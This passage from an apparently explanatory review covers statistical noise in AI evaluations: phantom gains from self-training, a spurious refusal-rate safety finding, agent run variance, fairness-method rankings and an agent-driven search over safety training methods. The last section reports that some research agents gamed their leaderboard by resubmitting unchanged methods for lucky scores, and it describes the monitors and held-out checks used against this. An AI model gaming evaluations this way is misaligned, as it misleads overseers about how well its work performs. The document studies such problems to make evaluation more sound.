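- Distillation trains on correct answers from a larger model, and served as a positive control, a method that ought to work.

They also ran the same evaluation on an unchanged copy of the model. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the copy appeared to lose the ability to solve nine of the 200 maths problems and gain the ability to solve six others. Its score fell by only 1.5 points, but a problem-by-problem report would have shown 1.5 lost abilities for each one gained. In two repeats of the comparison, 8.0% and 4.5% of the verdicts changed.

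Xu and colleagues then tested whether batching was the cause. When they sent 64 requests at a time, 16 of 200 verdicts changed between two passes, compared with four when they sent one request at a time. Batching therefore explains most of the changes, and the rest may come from other customers' requests on the same server.

Their remedy was to draw 128 answers per problem at a higher temperature and estimate how often the model succeeds. A problem counts as solved if the estimated success rate is above 59% and unsolved if it is below 41%. Otherwise it keeps its previous status. With this rule, the untrained copy lost one of the 200 problems and gained none. On a larger set of 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time, 18.9% changed status when judged by single answers and 0.8% when judged by the new rule.

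Some changes in the trained models were far too large to be noise. On the larger set, STaR lost 106 problems and majority-vote training lost 88, while untrained copies evaluated the same number of times typically lost eight. STaR's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run. Comparison with the control confirmed that self-training destroys some abilities, but also showed that single answers are a poor way to count the losses.

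### Why the obvious repair failed

A second statistic is meant to show whether training gives a model new abilities. Researchers take the problems that the original model failed in every attempt and count how many the trained model solves at least once. Xu and colleagues applied this to 60 problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The untrained copy failed 25 of them in all 128 attempts. When evaluated again, it solved seven of those 25, so it seemed to have gained the ability to solve 28% of them.

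An unchanged model can appear to improve because of how the problems are selected. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. It has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, which would put the problem on the "unreached" list. If the same model then makes another 128 attempts, it has a 72% chance of at least one success.

Each of the unchanged copy's seven apparent gains rested on a single success in 128 attempts. Requiring at least two successes eliminated all seven false gains, but this threshold was suggested by the same results and tested on only this one comparison.

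Xu and colleagues had more controls than they first used. Each training run began with a fresh evaluation of the untrained model, so they had 11 evaluations of the same model. Treating each one as "before" and each of the others as "after" gives 11 × 10 = 110 comparisons, and any apparent gain in them is false.

| Successes required | Untrained, one comparison | Untrained, 110 comparisons | Majority-vote training | Distillation |
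| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 36.4% |

The false rate was 5.8% (95% interval 3.8% to 7.8%) when two successes were required, and it reached 13.6% in the worst comparison. Majority-vote training scored 4.8%, or one problem out of 21. That is no better than the untrained model's average, although it would have looked like a small real gain against a false rate of zero. The single control had given estimates of 28%, which was too high, and 0%, which was too low.

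### A test against a pooled baseline

Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a test for each problem. They pooled the 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts and compared it with the trained model's 128 using Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability that so many of the successes would fall among the trained model's attempts if training had changed nothing.

For example, suppose the baseline never solves a problem and the trained model solves it once. The trained model made 128 of the 1,536 attempts, so if training had no effect, there was an 8.3% chance that a single success would be the trained model's. The chance that two successes would both be the trained model's was 0.7%. Xu and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate at 5% across the 60 problems, which in practice meant a cutoff of about 1% for the two methods they checked. At that cutoff, the trained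 model needed two successes on a previously unsolved problem to count as improved on it.

To test the procedure, they held out each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model. None produced a detection. This is encouraging evidence that the false alarm rate is near zero, but 11 evaluations are too few to rule out a rate as high as 24%.

The test could still detect real improvements. It found gains on 33 to 37 of the 60 problems in the three distillation runs, compared with 19, 4 and 4 in the three majority-vote runs. On the 22 problems that the original model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, distillation improved 8 to 11 per run, while the self-training methods improved zero to two. The original model failed every attempt on only ten problems. Across all runs, distillation improved five of these and the self-training methods together improved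 two, a difference too small to show that only distillation adds new abilities.

### A false safety finding

Xu and colleagues also checked whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A first test with 10 prompts suggested that STaR had lowered the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, in line with earlier reports that such training reduces safety. With so few prompts, just one changing from always refused to never refused would cause the same drop.

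They then ran this test three times on the same stored models, using 50 prompts with four answers each. STaR's refusal rate fell by 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points, and the rate for majority-vote training fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point fall was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 19.6 points, so a team that had done only that run could have published it as a safety finding.

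Even the larger test, with 200 answers, was too small. Four answers to one prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information than answers to four different prompts. After allowing for this, Xu and colleagues calculated that the test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. They conclude that any real change is smaller than that, but the smallest change a test can reliably detect is not an upper limit on the true change. They don't claim that self-training is harmless. The average fall over the three majority-vote tests was 4.5 points, which would matter in practice if it were real. Finding out whether it is real would take several times as many prompts.

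### Run-to-run variation in agents

Agents take many steps, so an early difference has more chances to affect the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to fix real software issues. The paper tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and at two temperatures. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations gave 60,000 attempts.

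The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce it. One agent's scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be just noise.

With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs of an unchanged model has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. The model would appear to improve by at least 2 points about 17% of the time, and by at least 3 points about 8% of the time. If someone ran it ten times and reported only the best run, the expected gain over its average score would be 2.3 points, which is why agents that rerun a model for a lucky score are a concern.

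The initial difference between two runs can be very small. In one pair, the agent was asked to change part of Django, a web framework, and its reasoning at temperature 0 was the same for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first, the agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

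### What a frozen control costs and how many it takes

The dedicated frozen controls in *Phantom Gains* cost $340 of the study's $3,171. The 110 comparisons cost nothing extra, because they reused evaluations that the training runs needed anyway. Safety tests with short answers can cost less than the dedicated controls. All the repeated refusal and general knowledge tests together cost about $2.

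Agents take more compute to test. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Their self-hosted models used about 3,500 GPU hours over 80 runs of the benchmark, or 44 per run, so nine runs of one agent would take about 400 GPU hours.

To find out how many controls are enough, Xu and colleagues recalculated the 5.8% false rate from every subset of their 11 evaluations. With four evaluations, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. With nine, it ranged from 4.3% to 6.6%, and they treat this as the point where it settles. Nine is probably too few, because any two subsets of nine share at least seven evaluations and must give similar estimates. The result is also for a statistic based on rare successes on about two dozen problems, and an average score may need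 fewer repeats.

A calculation can sometimes replace the control. For success rates estimated from 128 answers, a simple binomial model predicted three false gains and four false losses on the larger problem set, and the controls typically showed four false gains and three false losses. But for single answers at temperature 0, the same approach predicts no changes, while the control showed changes on 18.9% of the problems.

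A frozen control can also miss errors that arise only when a model changes. After one round of distillation, the model wrote longer answers, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The grader counted these unfinished answers as wrong, which made distillation look like the most destructive method. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, though this may overstate the improvement because easier problems tend to need shorter answers. The frozen model's answers stayed the same length, so the problem showed up only in the count of unfinished answers.

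Repeating an evaluation on the same prompts also doesn't measure how much the result depends on which prompts were chosen. In the running example, suppose that each of the 100 prompts either always gets past the undefended model or never does. A frozen control would return the same attack success rate every time, but the standard error from the choice of prompts would still be 4 points. In Ayyagari's rankings, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable under the main judge, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts. Running the judge more often would not have separated them.

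## What happened when many bias-mitigation methods were ranked together?

Bias-mitigation methods improved fairness scores far more often than expected by chance, but which method ranked first depended on the metric, the dataset and the training settings. Some of these methods change the training data, some change how the model learns, and others adjust the finished model's decisions. Researchers were comparing many of them at once before jailbreak defences existed, usually with several related metrics and only a few datasets.

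### Two fairness metrics that can conflict

The statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision, such as a loan. The equal opportunity difference is the same gap measured only among people who merit the decision, such as applicants who would repay. Zero is the best score on both metrics.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay it. A bank's model approves 48 of the men, all of whom would repay. The bank then changes its decisions about women twice.

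| | Approved women who would repay | Approved women who would default | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 12 | 0 | 36 points | 40 points |
| After the first change | 24 | 0 | 24 points | 0 |
| After the second change | 30 | 18 | 0 | 20 points |

The first change improves both scores. The second removes the gap in approval rates but creates a new gap among people who would repay, because the bank now approves every woman who would repay but only 80% of the men who would. If the men's approvals stay the same, the bank can close both gaps only by rejecting some women who would repay and approving the same number of women who would default.

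### The 2022 comparison of 17 methods

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and medical care. The datasets covered between 1,000 and 45,222 people each. Three had two protected attributes, such as sex and race, and the other two had one, which made eight tasks. The 17 methods came from 12 techniques, because three techniques had several settings that each counted as a method.

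Chen and colleagues applied the methods to seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, giving 56 combinations of task and model. They trained each combination 50 times with each method and 50 times without any, using a new random split into training and test data each time. They then used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of scores by their ranks, to check at the 5% level whether each method made a difference.

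They measured fairness with the two metrics above and two others. The average odds difference averages the gap in true positive rates (here, approvals among people who would repay) and the gap in false positive rates (approvals among people who would default). The error rate difference is the gap in the share of wrong decisions.

Fairness improved significantly in 46% of the tests. The share ranged by fairness metric from 24% for the error rate difference to 59% for statistical parity. Only seven methods improved fairness significantly in more than half of their tests. The best, Learning Fair Representations, which re-encodes the data to obscure which group each person belongs to, did so in 71%. The worst, one setting of Calibrated Equalized Odds, did so in 23%.

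The next table gives the average rank of four methods over the 56 combinations. A rank of 1 is best, and 17 equally good methods would each average 9.

| Method | Statistical parity | Average odds | Equal opportunity | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning Fair Representations | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Equalized Odds Post-processing | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reweighting | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds (weighted) | 14 | 15 | 14 | 5 |

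The method with the best average rank on the first three metrics had the worst average rank on the fourth, the error rate difference, where the method that came last on the first three tied for first. Changes in the first three metrics were strongly correlated with each other (0.69 to 0.91), so leading on all three does not count as three separate successes. Changes in the error rate difference were weakly and negatively correlated with changes in the other three.

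### Did the results exceed chance?

Chen and colleagues' design implies 3,752 fairness tests. If no method had any effect, about 5% of the tests would be significant, and half of those, about 94, would show an improvement. The study found about 1,700 significant improvements. Most methods had 224 tests, so chance would give each of them about six significant improvements, but even the worst method had about 50.

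The true number of false positives could be higher than 94, because all 50 runs used the same records. If the 1,000 people in the credit dataset happen to suit a method, they will suit it in most of the splits, and the test will count this as a real effect. The results are therefore more reliable for these datasets than for new people. Still, this seems unlikely to raise the rate of false improvements from 2.5% to close to 46%.

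The order of the methods is less certain than the existence of effects. In the worst case, all the tasks and models that share a dataset would produce the same ranking, so the 56 combinations would amount to only about five independent rankings. If all 17 methods were equally good, the top one would then be expected to have an average rank of about 5 by chance. Learning Fair Representations, with an average rank of 2, would still stand out, but Equalized Odds Post-processing, with average ranks of 4 and 5, would not.

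### How a constant answer gets a perfect score

Part of Learning Fair Representations' lead may come from a weakness in the metrics. A model that rejects everyone treats both groups identically, so it gets a perfect score of zero on statistical parity, average odds and equal opportunity. Only the error rate difference can reveal the problem. In the loan example, rejecting everyone is the wrong decision for 60% of the men and 30% of the women, a difference of 30 points.

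Learning Fair Representations shows the same pattern, with excellent ranks on three metrics and the worst rank on the fourth. It also caused large, significant losses in accuracy and similar measures in 89% of its tests, compared with 10% for Reweighting, which only changes how much each training example counts. A method that pushes predictions towards a single answer would be expected to produce these results, but the ranks alone don't prove that Learning Fair Representations does this.

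Chen and colleagues also used Fairea, a null baseline designed for this problem. It replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the most common answer in the data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. These replacements don't target bias, but they shrink the fairness gaps while lowering accuracy. A real method should lose less accuracy than Fairea does for the same gain in fairness. Reweighting either met this standard or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, more often than any other method. The weighted version of Calibrated Equalized Odds did so in 13%. Across all methods, 25% of runs made both fairness and performance worse. Fairea doesn't work for the error rate difference, because replacing predictions can widen that gap.

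A different method, Fairway, came first on a third criterion: it had the best trade-off in 30% of scenarios, the largest share of any method. Fairway removes ambiguous training examples and then optimises for performance and fairness together.

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, object to such comparisons, including the 17-method study, because the methods don't all approve the same number of people. On the income dataset, where 23.9% of people have the favourable label, one method gave a favourable decision to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%. With two groups of equal size, a method that approves 0.5% of people can't have a statistical parity difference above 1 point, however unfairly it chooses them. More random splits would not remove this advantage for methods that approve few people, but comparing methods at the same approval rate would.

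### How tuning changed the winner

Chen and colleagues used default or fixed settings for their models. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, tested whether such choices determine which method ranks first. They started from an earlier benchmark in which HSIC, a method that penalises statistical dependence on group membership, ranked first of seven methods. That benchmark used one set of hyperparameters for every method. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) and the batch size (how many examples each step uses).

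Ganesh and colleagues reran the seven methods on seven datasets while varying the learning rate, batch size, model design, random seed and strength of mitigation. On the income dataset, HSIC had the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy under the original settings, but PRemover and DiffDP equalled or beat it under others. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the previously good methods failed to train properly, while AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had not stood out before, achieved good fairness scores.

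They also criticise the benchmark for averaging over datasets. HSIC was not the clear leader on the reoffending and credit datasets, which are small and for which the benchmark used small training batches. A plausible reason is that HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, and small batches contain fewer pairs. Most of the datasets were large, so the average hid this weakness. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but was competitive on reoffending. An average is still useful to someone who needs one method for many unknown datasets, but it is a poor guide for someone with a single small dataset.

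Finally, Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's best trade-offs across all settings and seeds. Three methods were then competitive on the income dataset, and all seven were on the credit dataset. This comparison is closer to practice, because developers would tune a method before using it. But choosing the best runs also favours lucky ones, especially on the credit dataset, which has only 1,000 people. The near-tie there is therefore weak evidence that the seven methods are equally good.

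If several methods are about equally fair and accurate, developers can choose between them on other grounds, such as training time. On a large census dataset, DiffDP trained in 6 minutes 50 seconds and HSIC in 10 minutes 5 seconds.

### When random seeds matter

Fairness scores can vary widely between training runs even when overall performance barely changes, because the scores can depend on small groups. For example, if five predictions change for a group of 50 people in a test set of 1,000, the group's approval rate can move by 10 points, while overall accuracy moves by at most half a point.

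Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced the variation to the order in which neural networks see their training examples. They trained 50 networks to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000, and tracked each network's average odds difference, a fairness score, over 200 passes through the data. When the networks had different random starting values but saw the data in the same order, their scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the networks had the same starting values but saw the data in different orders, the correlation was 0.04.

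Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the least represented category. The share that changed during training was almost twice as large as in any other category. Fairness scores also varied widely when the networks used any of three mitigation methods.

The last examples a network sees during training influence it most. One more training pass, with the examples in a deliberately balanced order, made an ordinary network about as fair as networks trained with standard mitigation methods. In a comparison with one run per method, a method could therefore look effective only because its examples came in a lucky order.

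Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness varied about as much between passes through the training data within one run as between separate runs. Researchers can therefore estimate the noise from 50 versions of a network saved late in one run, instead of training 50 networks. If a developer keeps the fairest of those versions, its measured fairness may be partly luck (the winner's curse).

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a research copy of a system that a Canadian college uses to identify students at risk of not completing their programmes. They tested six ways of adjusting its predictions and reran one of them, called Bias Mitigation, with 20 seeds. The seed made almost no difference to the number of predictions changed. Every run changed 706 of 42,138 predictions for residency and none for gender. For age, 19 runs changed 86 predictions and the other changed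 87.

The original model stayed fixed in these runs, and the only random step was fitting a logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution that the fitting procedure finds from almost any start. Seeds matter little when a method fits a simple model like this or applies fixed rules to an existing model's scores, and most when it trains a neural network and at least one group is small.

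Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a method works. McConvey and colleagues' version of Bias Mitigation assumes that the smallest group is the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. In all 20 runs, the method raised the international figure to 95.6% and widened the gap. Among international students who did not succeed, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%, so the college would have overlooked more students who needed help.

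Repeating the runs with different seeds also did not measure the uncertainty from the choice of test data. The test set had only 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded. The system correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18, or 66.7%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 88%. This figure was identical for all 20 seeds. Three of the other methods raised it to 72.2%, a gain of more than five points that came from correctly predicting one more student.

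### A simulation with no bias to correct

A simulation can include a condition with no unfairness to remove, so that any differences in fairness between methods come from noise or from side effects of the methods. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) included such a condition in a study of five simple, illustrative lending policies. These policies were not the standard mitigation methods discussed above, and they differed mainly in how they treated applicants whose chance of repaying was uncertain.

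The simulated data had separate controls for several kinds of bias, such as records that understate one group's repayments. Lee and colleagues set all of them to zero and ran the policies with five random seeds. They expected nearly tied ranks, and the policies did perform similarly. One policy, which also counts the estimated gains and losses from loans it refuses, still earned less profit than the others, and since there was no bias to correct, the policy itself caused the shortfall.

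When bias was present, the ranking depended on the type of bias. The less profitable policy ranked well on fairness when the repayment records were biased, but worst when the measure of applicants' resources was distorted.

Lee and colleagues printed the scores alongside the ranks, so readers can see how far apart the methods' scores are. Readers can also compare a method's lead in the other conditions with the spread of scores in the no-bias condition, though five seeds give only a rough estimate of that spread.

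Researchers can't set the bias in real records to zero, but they could shuffle the group labels among people in the test set. The groups would then differ only by chance, so any remaining fairness gap would show how large a gap chance can produce in groups of that size.

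## What happens when AI agents search through hundreds of safety methods?

When AI agents try hundreds of safety methods, the best score overstates how good the winning method is. In a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, the gains were still too large for luck to explain. Luck matters more for the study's finer claims, such as which method is best and how far the agents beat human researchers. In two days, five agents can test about ten times as many methods as the jailbreak surveys discussed earlier covered.

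### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents can find training methods that make models behave better. They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
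- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, they picked a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work and a shared leaderboard, wrote a training program, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, sent the trained model to a separate evaluator, and then started on its next method. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, and a typical failure had roughly 150 scored methods.

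The score combines three to five safety benchmarks with about 200 test items each. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of headroom closed = (new score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The final score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50%, while one that closes 90%, 90% and 1% scores about 20%. If a method fails to improve the result on even one benchmark, its score is zero, so a lucky result on another isn't enough.

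The study has four safeguards against misleading winners:

- **A held-out benchmark** tests the same failure in a different setting. The agents never saw it, and file permissions kept them from reading it.
- **A behavioural audit** uses Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the target model, and a judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Nobody used the audit to choose among methods in the main experiments.
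- **Larger models**, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, show whether a method works beyond the model it was developed on.
- **Frozen method papers** record each method and its rationale before any results exist, so an agent can't invent a rationale afterwards.

Frozen papers don't correct for the number of methods tried, since the top-ranked method among 150 honest proposals will still have benefited from luck. They do preserve a record of how many methods the agents tried, which readers need to estimate the effect of luck.

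### How much of the winning score is luck?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best score is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". For a rough upper estimate of this bias, we can assume three benchmarks with 200 pass/fail items each, an untrained model that scores 50% on all of them, and 150 equally good methods with independent errors.

A method that closes 26% of the headroom, as the sycophancy winner did, scores 63% on each benchmark, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The headroom covers only half the scale, so the standard error of the share closed is twice as large, or 6.8 points. Combining three benchmarks reduces it to about 3.9 points. The best of 150 equal methods should lead by the 2.65 standard errors calculated earlier, or about 10 points.

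The table repeats this calculation at each winner's score. It also lists the best human idea, which scores zero if it failed a check on the model's general capabilities.

| Failure | Winner's score | Estimated inflation, in points | Best human idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 96% | 3 | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 7 | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 8 | 10% |
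| Social bias | 60% | 9 | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 9 | none submitted |
| Power seeking | 41% | 10 | 0% |
| Hallucination | 40% | 10 | none submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 10 | none submitted |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 10 | 12% |

The real inflation is probably smaller. Scores rose during each search, so most early methods had no chance of winning, and all methods were scored on the same test items, so their errors were partly shared. If there were 20 equally good contenders and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimated inflation would fall to about 5 points for sycophancy and 3 for deception.

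Other factors could make the inflation larger. Training the same method twice gives different models, which adds noise that the calculation omits. If the untrained score were 80% instead of 50%, the headroom would be much smaller and the estimate for sycophancy would nearly double. The study allowed untrained scores up to 90% and benchmarks with as few as 25 items, so the inflation could be larger for some failures.

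A useless method would score above zero only if it beat the untrained model by luck on all three benchmarks, which happens about one time in eight. If all 150 methods were useless, then under the same assumptions about 19 would score above zero, and the best would close around 10% of the headroom. Every winner closed more than that, though the margin for sycophancy would be thin if the untrained scores were high.

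One of the study's side experiments suggests that the sycophancy result didn't come just from picking the best of many methods. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In one run the agents could create any training data, and in another they could use only public data. Each run tried at least 150 methods, and the best closed 4.5% and 6.0% of the headroom, respectively. These methods weren't placebos, because the winners closed 37% and 41% of the headroom on one benchmark. But they barely improved another, and their combined scores stayed far below 26%.

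### Reruns for luck

Agents can also exploit noise on purpose. A monitor searched the agents' transcripts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones, confirming 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

A gain of two or three points, like the one calculated earlier for rerunning a coding agent, can move a good method up several places but isn't enough to make a bad one win. One rerun of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard. No other kind of cheating reached the top three, and no confirmed cheating attempt became a reported winner.

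Removing identical reruns doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can make a trivial change to the leading method and get a new noisy score without breaking any rule. The agents could read and extend one another's code, and they often settled on a single approach. In the sycophancy search, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Near-copies also have similar true quality, so which of them ranks first depends largely on luck.

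### What the held-out tests protect

The held-out benchmarks give the best evidence that the methods work. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that was not used to rank it. If the methods had no effect, ten improvements out of ten would happen in about one in 1,000 studies.

For the audit and the larger models, Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark, so the chosen method's benchmark score is slightly inflated. With three candidates, 200 items and a score near 50%, the inflation would be at most about 3 points. The audit scores don't have this bias, and the trained model did better on them for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also carried over to the larger models, each of which needed a new training run, so a lucky run on the small model can't explain them.

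These tests also guard against methods that exploit the peculiarities of a benchmark, which can produce much bigger errors than luck. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark and 69.4% on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. A method can therefore do well on a single held-out benchmark and still fail elsewhere.

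The winner's success on held-out tests doesn't show that it is better than its rivals. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using 100 conversations per method. Lower scores are safer.

| Audited model | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
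| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The median methods were about as safe as the winners. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher benchmark scores may stop improving safety beyond a certain point, that small models may have reached their limit, or that improvement may continue too slowly for this test to detect. Luck in the upper half of the ranking may also contribute. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The winning method for deception could still be somewhat safer than the median method, since each average has a margin of error of about 0.6.

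### The comparison with human researchers

The claim that agents beat experienced researchers rests on the benchmarks that the agents had been optimising, not on the held-out tests. For the comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. Chen and colleagues trained a model with each idea using three random seeds and scored it on those same benchmarks.

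The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human score is the best of one to seven. For jailbreaks, the gap is 57 points, far more than luck from the extra attempts could produce. For sycophancy, it is only 14 points, and luck could inflate the agents' score by up to 10 under the assumptions above. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but the true time is probably longer, because the highest noisy score so far tends to cross any fixed threshold too early.

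Feedback is an even bigger difference between the two sides than luck, because the agents could correct their mistakes 150 times while the researchers had no chance to correct theirs. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer test would let both sides revise their ideas equally often, then score each side's best method on new benchmarks.

Another comparison in the study does match the number of tries. The agents started from a human idea in 30 searches and chose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups reached similar scores. Both groups searched for a maximum under the same conditions, so the inflation should be about the same for each.

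Comparisons based on one search per condition are much weaker. The best sycophancy score after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents couldn't see one another's results, and rose to 29.4% when they had a stored literature review but no internet access. Chen and colleagues report that repeating a condition changed the score by more than these gaps, so the experiment can't show which tools help.

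### A lenient check for side effects

A safety method can also win by damaging the model in ways the score doesn't measure. The evaluator therefore tested general knowledge with 300 questions, mathematics with 200 and instruction following with 200. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the untrained model's. At these sample sizes, the check misses most drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

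Instruction following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Some failures share an untrained model, which makes their results dependent. Even allowing for that, the probability of all ten dropping would be only about 1 in 200 if the methods had no effect.

The rule is also more lenient than it looks, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the scores differ significantly at the 5% level. A direct test of the difference would detect drops of roughly 8 to 9 points, about 30% smaller, and would probably have rejected the five methods with the largest drops. In their web summary, Chen and colleagues describe the methods as "largely preserving general capability", which is more accurate than the paper's claim that they preserve it.

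Searching for the best method that passes a noisy check also favours methods that passed by luck. In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures at once. A separate check rejected models that refused more harmless requests than the original. The winner passed with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly at the limit. The highest-scoring model scored 48.0, against the winner's 21.6, but failed the check because it refused too many harmless requests. In the same experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

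### Random search and best-of-N controls

A high score from an agent could reflect good research decisions or just many attempts. Two controls can help distinguish these explanations. Random search makes the same number of attempts but picks them at random. Best-of-N samples N independent ideas from the same model, without showing it any results, and keeps the best. Both controls take the highest of many noisy scores, so they get a similar boost from luck. The following examples come mostly from general machine learning, not safety.

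Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, compared best-of-N with a search that used feedback. The task was to improve the training of a small language model, and OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed 80 ideas per round. The two were about equal at first, but the feedback search was ahead once it had results to learn from, and it stayed ahead at 160 and 240 ideas. This is good evidence that feedback helped, though it covers only one model on one task.

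Independent ideas can still account for much of an improvement. In a second task, training a model to solve maths problems, the starting method reached 48.0% accuracy. The best of 50 independent ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60.4%, and the best result from the search was 69.4%. Each idea's score was its highest accuracy at any point during training, so the best scores were selected twice, first within a training run and then across ideas.

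In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) tested an agent that made about 100 successive changes to a small model's design and training settings. Wijaya compared this agent with a control that searched designs at random, an agent that could change only the training settings, and the unchanged default. The study included 3,106 training runs on SMILES (a notation for molecules), protein sequences and English text.

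The full agent improved significantly faster than random search only on SMILES, where the agent limited to training settings did even better. On English, the full agent clearly beat the limited one, but its lead over random search wasn't significant. Three to five searches per condition are too few to rule out moderate differences.

Random search also kept the default training settings, which the agent could change, so the agent's lead on SMILES may come from tuning those settings rather than from better designs. Wijaya ran the unchanged default only once and treated its score as constant over 100 attempts. Comparing the best of 100 runs with a single run favours the agent even if none of its changes help. A frozen control for this study would be the best score from training the default 100 times with different seeds.

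### When each winner becomes the next starting point

Luck can accumulate when agents build on earlier winners. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrote a research agent's code 99 times. The program accepted a rewrite if it scored higher than the current version on data hidden from the agent under test. It accepted seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

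Because the data are hidden, the agent can't optimise its answers directly, but the program still used the data to compare 99 rewrites, so the winner's score is biased. Srikanth and colleagues warn that noise can lead the program to adopt a worse version and base later rewrites on it. The program can also reject a better version because the current one got a lucky score.

They therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks, and the final version beat the original on all of them. The benefit of the later changes is less certain, because the final version clearly beat the one accepted at step 47 on only one benchmark and was about equal on the other three. The final agent included a rule for avoiding candidates with lucky scores, but when the team replayed past runs, the rule never changed which candidate the agent chose.

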